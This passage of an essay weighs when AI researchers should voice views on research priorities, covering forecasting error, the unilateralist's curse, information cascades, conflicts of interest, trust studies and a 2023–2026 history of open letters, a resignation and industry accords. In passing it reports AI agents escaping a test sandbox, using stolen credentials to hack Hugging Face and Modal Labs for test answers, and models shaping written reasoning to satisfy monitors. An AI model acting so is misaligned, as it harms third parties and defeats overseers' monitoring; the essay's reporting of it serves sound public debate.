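A researcher's legal risk grows as she moves from stating a view to arranging joint action. Balesni proposes that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and a researcher who publishes such a proposal is making an argument. If executives at rival labs adopted it as a binding promise, they would be agreeing on product design, and a court might ask whether the safety benefits justified the limit on competition. A researcher who wants such a promise can argue for it openly, but she should leave the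 negotiations to people with legal counsel, or ask a government to make the rule.

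## When an opinion should be withheld or qualified: error, imitation and legitimacy

A researcher may have influence, a considered view and little to lose by stating it, and still be wrong. Premise 5 of the argument therefore requires her view to be reliable enough to be useful. A view can be useful without being right every time, as long as listeners can tell how much weight to give it.

### What a researcher knows and what she guesses

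Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab says that the lab should double its monitoring team. She has run the tests, so she knows how often the monitors miss an AI agent copying forbidden files. She also understands the methods well enough to judge whether more staff would help. But her advice depends on a forecast of how soon agents will do work in which a missed attempt could be disastrous. If she adds that an accident would turn the public against AI, she may know no more about the politics than anyone who reads a newspaper.

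She can be fairly sure of each step in her argument and still doubt the conclusion. Say she is 70% sure that a bigger team would fix the monitors, and 60% sure that agents will do such dangerous work before anyone finds a cheaper fix. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 42%. Doubling the team may still be wise, because a 42% chance of preventing a disaster is worth several salaries. But a colleague who hears only "double the team" can't separate the measurement from the guesses. If she also gives the two percentages, the colleague can say which one they would change.

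Experts' forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. On AI, both had expected too little. Language models scored much higher than they had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated progress more than others did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting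 tournament?*

Subject knowledge therefore gave the specialists no overall advantage over skilled generalists. Their errors on AI were also in the same direction, so averaging more of their forecasts would not have removed the error. Test scores three years ahead are probably easier to predict than AI's effect on elections or jobs.

None of this is a reason to keep forecasts private, because a funder who ignores researchers' forecasts has to rely on somebody else's. The engineer should give a probability and a date so that others can check her forecast later. She should not hedge so much that she hides what she is sure of. Someone who can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90% may sound as if she doubts that the danger is serious, when she is certain that even 25% is far too high a risk to accept. She could say that first and then give the range. If the engineer has never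 thought about a question, she should say only that.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of many people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of the act tends to decide for everyone. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it makes some mistakes more likely as more people become free to make them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the group think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

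In their model, each of *N* people wants to act only if the act would do good. Nobody knows the act's true value, so each person estimates it with an independent random error. If the act is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 20 people and a 5% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless.

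The formula assumes that people make their errors independently. If all 20 rely on the same faulty experiment, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone acts falls to 5%. Colleagues in one field share some of their evidence, so the true figure usually lies between 5% and the formula's result.

Suppose 20 researchers know a way for AI agents to evade a lab's monitors. If one of them publishes the method, other labs can fix the weakness, but anyone who wants agents to evade monitors can also use it, and nobody can undo the publication. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group acts about as often as it should. They could share their evidence or hold a vote. If they can't consult one another, each could estimate the value of publishing as if she were the most optimistic of the 20, because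 her decision matters only if nobody else would publish. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero, but if four people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

Publishing an opinion usually leaves time for others to disagree before anyone acts on it. An essay arguing that labs should publish the method doesn't release it, and readers can compare the essay with others first. Bostrom and colleagues contrast the unilateralist's curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century finding about groups that pool their judgements. If 11 people are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. Adding people makes the majority more reliable, but it also tends to make the most extreme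 estimate more extreme, which matters when one person can act alone. So the curse is a strong reason not to release a dangerous method alone, but a weak reason to keep quiet about research priorities. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", and a group can't vote sensibly if those who disagree hide their reasons.

There are exceptions when voicing an opinion could cause harm. If an essay on why monitoring needs more money would reveal how to evade the monitors, its author should say that a serious flaw exists and give the details only to people who can fix it. A remark can also harm people who had no say in it. Neel Nanda feared that managers would judge safety researchers as a group. If he is right, any one of 20 colleagues could damage the others' standing with a reckless interview. They could repair that damage, but Bostrom and colleagues point out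 that undoing even a reversible mistake wastes effort.

The same arithmetic applies when one person can block something. If a panel of 20 publishes advice only when everyone agrees, and each member has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to good advice, there is a 64% chance that good advice goes unpublished. If the panel instead decides by majority and lets members attach dissenting opinions, as judges do in many courts, one member can no longer block good advice by mistake.

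Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. His leak is an awkward case for the theory because most of the people with access presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so he would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a fairer vote might have included outsiders. They also accept that more conformity could make matters worse if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

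Fear of dismissal is a pressure of that kind. If it stops nine out of ten people who would otherwise have published the method, each of the 20 has a 0.5% chance of publishing instead of 5%, and the chance that at least one of them does falls from 64% to about 10%. But if 16 of the 20 privately support a sensible change in the lab's priorities, and fear silences the same proportion, only one or two will say so. Fear therefore gives some protection against rash disclosures, but it also hides opinions that are useful mainly when many people express them.

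### When agreement adds nothing

Widespread agreement can also mislead people. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people copy earlier speakers and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information.

Suppose researchers at a meeting take turns saying whether a funder should support work on monitoring AI agents or on understanding models' inner workings. Each has her own evidence, which favors the better option two times in three, and each hears what everyone before her said.

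| Speaker | Her own evidence favours | What she has heard | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monitoring | Nothing | Monitoring |
| Beth | Monitoring | One vote for monitoring | Monitoring |
| Carla | Inner workings | Two votes for monitoring | Monitoring |
| Dina | Inner workings | Three votes for monitoring | Monitoring |

Carla's reasoning is sensible, because Ana's and Beth's answers reveal two pieces of evidence for monitoring and she has only one against it. But Carla would have said "monitoring" whatever her evidence was. Dina can work this out, so she learns nothing from Carla's answer and is in the same position Carla was, as is everyone who speaks after her. The funder hears a unanimous panel, although the four women's evidence is evenly split.

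If speakers who face a tie follow their own evidence, a cascade like this settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join it. If 51 people instead wrote down what their own evidence favoured before the discussion, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a hundred. Carla could also have prevented the cascade by saying, "I lean towards monitoring because of what Ana and Beth said, but my own results point the other way." Dina would then have known that the evidence so far was two to one in favour of monitoring, and her own would have made it two to two.

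Cascades differ from pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide what they believe. Carla sincerely believes what she says, so an anonymous survey after the meeting would still count her as a supporter of monitoring. Researchers can guard against cascades by writing down their own view before they read anyone else's. When they state it publicly, they should say how much of it comes from other people. For example, a researcher might write that she puts the chance of a serious accident at 10% based on the evidence she has examined, and at 30% after hearing from colleagues whose work she hasn't checked. A reader who already knows those colleagues' views can then avoid counting them twice.

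The organisers of an open letter could do something similar by asking people for their reasons before showing them the list of signatories. Famous names at the top of the list may attract people who would not have signed because of the argument alone, and readers can't tell from the letter how many such people signed.

A researcher can guard against cascades and still consult others to avoid the unilateralist's curse if she forms her view alone, then compares it with her colleagues' before she does anything irreversible.

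### Who gains from the advice

Almost everyone who knows enough about AI research to advise on it stands to gain or lose from the advice. A lab employee with shares benefits if investors think the company's models are safe and ahead of its rivals' models. A safety researcher's next grant may depend on funders taking the danger seriously. A professor with four GPUs would benefit if the field valued work that needs little compute. A researcher will also find it hard to recommend that the field abandon the method that made her famous, and someone who gave up a well-paid job in protest has a reason to keep believing that the danger justified leaving.

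A company can also benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals a larger share of their revenue. If every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on safety audits, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, and a rival with $50 million would spend 10%. The larger company might sincerely want the audits and still gain from them. A small company that opposes them has just as clear an interest in saving its $5 million. California's frontier AI act limits this problem by placing its main duties on large developers.

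A speaker's interest in the answer changes how much listeners can learn from her opinion, but doesn't make it worthless. Imagine that an employee with shares in her lab would call its safety work adequate 90% of the time if it was adequate, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely should become only 60% confident that the work is adequate after hearing her say so. If the employee says the work is inadequate, the outsider should become 80% confident that it is, because the employee had a reason to say the opposite. Similarly, a safety researcher whose grant depends on a danger is most informative when she says the danger is smaller than her funder thinks.

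Excluding everyone with an interest would leave mostly people who know little about the subject, so disclosure is usually a better remedy than silence. A researcher who gives advice should disclose her employer, her main funders and any shares she holds in companies that the advice would affect. Disclosure may also protect her credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, cite earlier research in which a persuasive tone lowered people's trust in scientists, but not when the scientists were open about their motives. People who make decisions need stricter rules than people who give advice. A grant officer can publish an essay about a field in which her former students work, but she shouldn't decide which of them get grants.

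### The objection that nobody elected researchers

Researchers who are well informed and have nothing to gain still have no mandate to set priorities for everyone else, and they can't assume that the public shares theirs. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave public health an average priority of 4.49, energy problems 4.38, poverty 4.09 and military technology 3.10. They thought scientists did too little about poverty in particular and gave military technology more priority than they should. The questions didn't cover AI research, but the answers show that people have opinions about what scientists should prioritize.

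Taken strictly, the objection leads back to the view of some panellists in 2015 that AI researchers should present only facts. The political scientist Roger Pielke offers more choices in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles for a scientist. Suppose a legislator wants to know what to do about AI agents that evade monitoring:

- A pure scientist publishes her results and leaves the legislator to find them.
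- A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how many attempts the monitors missed.
- An issue advocate argues for one policy, such as compulsory audits.
- An honest broker sets out the audits, a research fund, a limit on what agents may do and the option of doing nothing, with the costs of each.

All four roles have drawbacks and benefits, and Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, calls advocacy a legitimate choice for an individual scientist. The best reply to the objection is that stating a view isn't the same as deciding. A researcher who argues for audits leaves the legislator free to reject them, and gives the legislator's constituents an argument they can use or dispute. Her silence wouldn't let the public decide, because executives and funders, whom the public didn't elect, would go on setting priorities with less criticism.

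This reply works less well for people whose opinions others treat as orders. When the head of a foundation says that one line of work matters most, applicants will change their proposals. The reply also fails if a scientist presents a value judgement as a finding. If a scientist says "The tests prove that we must pause", a listener who distrusts the conclusion has little choice but to distrust the tests.

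Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested whether that difference affects trust. They use "epistocrat" for a scientist who claims that the evidence dictates a policy. They ran three experiments, each with nearly 2,000 people, on German disputes about closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves. Participants read a short news item in which a fictitious professor reported a finding and recommended a policy. In one version he said that politicians must now listen to the science. In the other he reported the same finding and leaned towards the same policy, but said that society should discuss how to weigh the finding against other concerns.

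Participants then rated their trust in him on a seven-point scale. In the disputes over flights and wolves, the professor who invited discussion scored between 0.37 and 0.45 points higher. The gain was only 0.15 points when he favoured closing schools, and practically zero when he favoured opening them. In the flights dispute, the gain was larger among people who disagreed with his policy. These effects are small, but inviting discussion requires a researcher to give up little, since she can still say what she prefers. However, every version of the professor recommended a policy, so the experiments can't show whether participants would have trusted him more if he had kept to the facts.

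### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Some scientists stay out of public debates because they fear that advocacy will damage their own credibility or that of science as a whole. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. The participants, 1,235 Americans according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, read a short biography of a fictitious climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. Versions of the post ranged from a report of recent evidence to a call for a particular policy. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*, written by a member of the research team, Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he urged action on climate change or called for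 lower emissions from coal-fired power stations. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* described that fall as slight.

A single Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and the experiment included no openly partisan statements. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the findings, warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that scientists should not mistake them for a "green light" to say anything they like.

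The effect of a recommendation on a scientist's credibility also depends on the topic. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans a scientist who either gave only information or also recommended a solution, on one of four topics. They later found errors in their data and published new figures in a correction (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). Compared with information alone, a controversial recommendation lowered scientists' credibility when the topic was flu (an estimated effect of −0.38) and raised it when the topic was severe weather (+0.26). For climate change there was almost no effect (−0.01). Motive was part of the explanation, since credibility depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

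Advocacy can even raise a researcher's credibility. In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 Dutch adults a text by a fictitious professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Those who read a version that urged people to do it found him more credible on average than those who read a neutral version, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But they were no more likely to feel called to action. Replacing tiles with plants is also uncontroversial, so the result may not extend to a researcher who wants to halt the training of large AI models, a proposal that is more controversial, like Wilson's on nuclear power stations.

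Political endorsements have much larger effects. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the 3,885 participants who favoured either Biden or Donald Trump. The table shows how much the endorsement changed their answers, in standard deviations.

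| Measure | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

A fall of 0.85 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of a typical group to about the bottom fifth. The endorsement also affected what people did. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had seen the endorsement. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

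Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that people learned something new about the journal and judged it accordingly. Zhang measured trust within minutes of showing people the endorsement, though, so the lasting effect may be smaller. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026), by Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues, reports three further experiments with 6,281 people, covering the 2020 and 2024 elections. Endorsements again lowered trust, mostly among moderates and conservatives.

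*Science shouldn't be political* draws on such evidence to argue that political involvement by scientists is rarely worth the loss of trust. That conclusion goes further than the experiments do, because a journal endorsing a candidate is very different from a researcher explaining what she thinks her field should study. Many people also want scientists to take part in policy. In the 68-country survey, only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. But some people who agree with this in general may object when a scientist advocates a policy they dislike.

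None of these experiments featured an AI researcher. The closest match for an opinion on research priorities is probably the version of Wilson who urged action without naming a party or a disputed technology, and he lost no noticeable credibility. An AI researcher who wants to keep an audience's trust has more reason to worry about tying her opinion to a political party than about expressing it.

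Pielke thinks institutions should be far more cautious than individuals, because their authority depends on serving everyone. But individuals who speak together can unintentionally make their institution seem partisan. In 2006 Pielke asked Frank Press, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, why the Academy had never studied President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in the 1980s. Press said that about 60% of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed any report, even one by a balanced committee. This is one man's explanation, given two decades later, but a scientific body that expects to advise governments on pacing AI development could face the same difficulty if most of its members had signed a letter demanding a halt. Members could reduce the risk by signing only as individuals. The body could also appoint a committee with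 differing views and publish any dissents, though a government that disliked the report might still point to the signatures.

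## What has followed when researchers spoke

If researchers never changed anything by speaking, premise 3 would be much weaker and premise 4 would hold for almost no one. AI researchers made several prominent public statements about what their field should do between 2023 and 2026, and later events give some idea of what each one achieved.

A change that follows a statement may have another cause. Suppose an engineer publishes an essay asking her lab to enlarge its monitoring team, and the team doubles a month later. To judge how much the essay contributed, we can ask whether practice moved in the direction she wanted, whether another cause came first, and whether the people who control the budget had already agreed. If the director had approved the extra positions before the essay was published, the essay didn't cause the team to grow.

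Outcomes also differ in value. A statement may attract attention and discussion but nothing more. It may lead someone with the power to change practice to make a promise, which is more valuable if it has a deadline and outsiders can check it. Or it may lead a lab or government to change its rules, its training runs, or how it uses its chips or staff.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The letter drew wide attention, but no leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched an AI company the same year.

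Few of the letter's signatories controlled a training run, so they had to persuade people who had strong reasons to refuse. Anthropic's chief executive still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, so labs would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But the letter also asked labs and governments to work on shared safety rules and oversight, much of which didn't require stronger models. More than three years after the letter, over 1,000 lab employees complained that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

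OpenAI kept advancing its models after the letter, but some of its own figures could mislead people into crediting the letter with a quiet pause. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first and most expensive stage of building it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the company's pretraining results barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI trained a larger model, GPT-4.5, and made most of its progress in later stages of training, above all by teaching models to reason.

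### Keeping written reasoning readable

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations made a much narrower request in a position paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The researchers warned that developers could lose this way of catching misbehaviour through their training choices. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to build the next model.

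This request had a better chance than the pause letter because it asked for less and the people who made it included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were also co-authors.

The companies now treat the subject as important. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a certain capability until they can show adequate safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also said the first such test should focus on whether people can monitor the model. That would be a stronger commitment than the paper asked for, but it is only a proposal so far.

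Meanwhile, models have become harder to monitor. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has made a similar concession. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. In principle, a model with that skill could write its reasoning to satisfy a monitor.

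Practice has therefore moved against the paper's main aim. The paper may still have had an effect, because labs might have given up readable reasoning sooner without it. Part of the trend also comes from greater capability, since a stronger model can solve in one step what a weaker one has to work through in writing. But the labs did not settle the matter in 2025. Pachocki now wants a successor to these monitors, and his co-author Mikita Balesni was still asking companies in the summer of 2026 to avoid less readable designs. Kaplan is more hopeful and thinks monitors can still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers make them more capable as the models grow.

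### The letter of July 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter warns that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

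The signatories didn't list the tools, but one might be a way for a country to check that a foreign data centre isn't secretly training a model above an agreed limit. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said they did not want a pause.

On the first day, the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the document. The researcher Andrew Trask used LinkedIn employee counts to estimate what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening. The list later reached 1,324 entries, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Neel Nanda was among those who signed by name.

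| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's totals include recruiters and salespeople, so they are a poor guide to the share of researchers who signed. Some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind, for example in its cloud business, which makes DeepMind's share too high. thezvi observes that senior people were more likely to sign. About 96% of employees at the three companies had not signed, but many may not have heard about the letter before it came out.

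### Who had already agreed

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter from the start, so they did not need persuading. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause when it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code.

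A more dramatic event also came first. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Nolan reported that Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it made OpenAI pause its own training.

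The breach probably explains many of the signatures, but perhaps not the letter itself. A week would have been very little time to agree on a text with OpenAI and collect 1,134 signatures, so the organisers may have started earlier. Alarm continued to grow after the letter appeared. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi reports that investigators found OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only because of the hack.

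This makes the letter's effect on the companies hard to measure. If the breach led employees to sign and executives to slow down, the slowdown would have come after the letter even if no executive had read it.

The letter could still affect people who did not know how many lab employees were worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge remedies pluralistic ignorance because each person learns what the others think, and learns that the others know it too. A public list of 867 names achieves some of this whatever governments do next. The letter also popularised the word "pacing". Amodei used the letter's title in his September essay and linked to its website, and OpenAI later presented its own proposals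 as a contribution to pacing.

### Critics of the letter

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported objections to the letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. This is a strong argument against American labs slowing alone, but the letter asks for international tools partly for that reason. Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules to keep smaller rivals out.

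Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Later events partly support him. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September to improve safety and security. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks that autumn. Companies can therefore slow down alone for a while, even under pressure from rivals. But neither stopped for long, and OpenAI said its pause came at a "real competitive cost".

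Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter. On the same day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly took the opposite side, complaining that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and saying that tight control of AI would mean abandoning American values. Zuckerberg decides how Meta uses its chips, so Zhao's signature is weak evidence about what the company will do.

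### One resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

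Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who can see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

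Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though this was a personal estimate and others in the field would give very different numbers. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission is more useful than the estimate, because a legislator can ask Anthropic whether it has a plan yet.

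Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. He wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the executives' new consensus came after Coxon's warning. Many readers will have assumed that the warning caused the consensus.

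There are good reasons to doubt this. Amodei named two things that had convinced him, faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face breach, and Coxon was not one of them. Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A long essay that commits a company to admitting outside evaluators also probably takes more than four days to prepare. But a chief executive has an obvious reason not to credit an employee who has just accused him of gambling with people's lives.

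If the essay had an 80% chance of appearing in September even without Coxon's resignation, then his resignation raised that chance by at most 20 percentage points and deserves at most a fifth of the credit for the essay. It may have helped the essay's reception more. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought that Coxon had made concern about safety mainstream and so prepared people to listen to Amodei.

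The other executives agreed with Amodei to different degrees. Altman supported pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they discovered. These statements also led to the antitrust suit filed six days after the essay.

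The promise about evaluators had a clear result. Anthropic admitted METR's staff in October, and OpenAI announced similar agreements in November. Anthropic's step needed only Amodei's decision. OpenAI's agreements are better evidence that speaking works, because Altman publicly accepted a specific proposal from a rival and his company acted on it within about two months. But Amodei headed OpenAI's main competitor and could offer to go first, which an ordinary researcher making the same proposal could not have done.

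### The White House accord

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto, Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". China's government-controlled press was hostile too. The *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, however, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company committed to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

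AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned against putting so much faith in self-policing when the labs had just disclosed several hacking incidents.

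On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for the controls should be in place, and the directors' committees should aim to have met. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the first date, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good.

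These promises have deadlines, but they respond to a different request from the one made in July. The accord doesn't limit how quickly anyone develops AI, and it involves no other country. It also leaves the main decisions to companies, which is what Coxon had objected to. On the day he signed it, Trump presented AI as a race with one winner.

One other step came closer to the letter's request. In September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline would let the two governments warn each other about accidents, and could be a first step towards the trust that international limits would require, but it wouldn't let either government check how fast the other's labs are moving. There is also no public evidence that the letter led to the hotline, and agents that break into other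 people's computers would give any two governments a reason to want one.

The accord had several likely causes besides researchers' statements. The meeting that produced it was meant to calm Americans' fears about AI, and AP also mentions opposition from both parties to new data centres. Coxon may have added to those fears, but so did the hacks, and people who object to a data centre near their homes may never have heard of him.

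### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's clearest change in practice was to postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment with human values. This became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from work on capabilities to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were moving. A total of about 150 would be less than 3% of the staff LinkedIn listed in July, but probably a much larger share of those who build models.

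Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, its staff may not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend the period.

These steps go in the direction that Coxon and many signatories wanted, but under the test, researchers' statements get only a modest share of the credit. Amodei controlled the training run and had already publicly supported slowing down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October and had said then that it was meant to protect the model against theft. Coxon had not complained about theft. The decision could have resulted from the breach, the resignation, ordinary security planning or all three.

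Outsiders can't easily confirm the size of the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in a filing to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic continued smaller experiments in the meantime, and released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 in November. Its outside evaluators could now check when the large run begins and whether staff respect the 14 days.

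Critics also suspect commercial motives. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already noted that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people to win rules that suited it. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate on AI is public.

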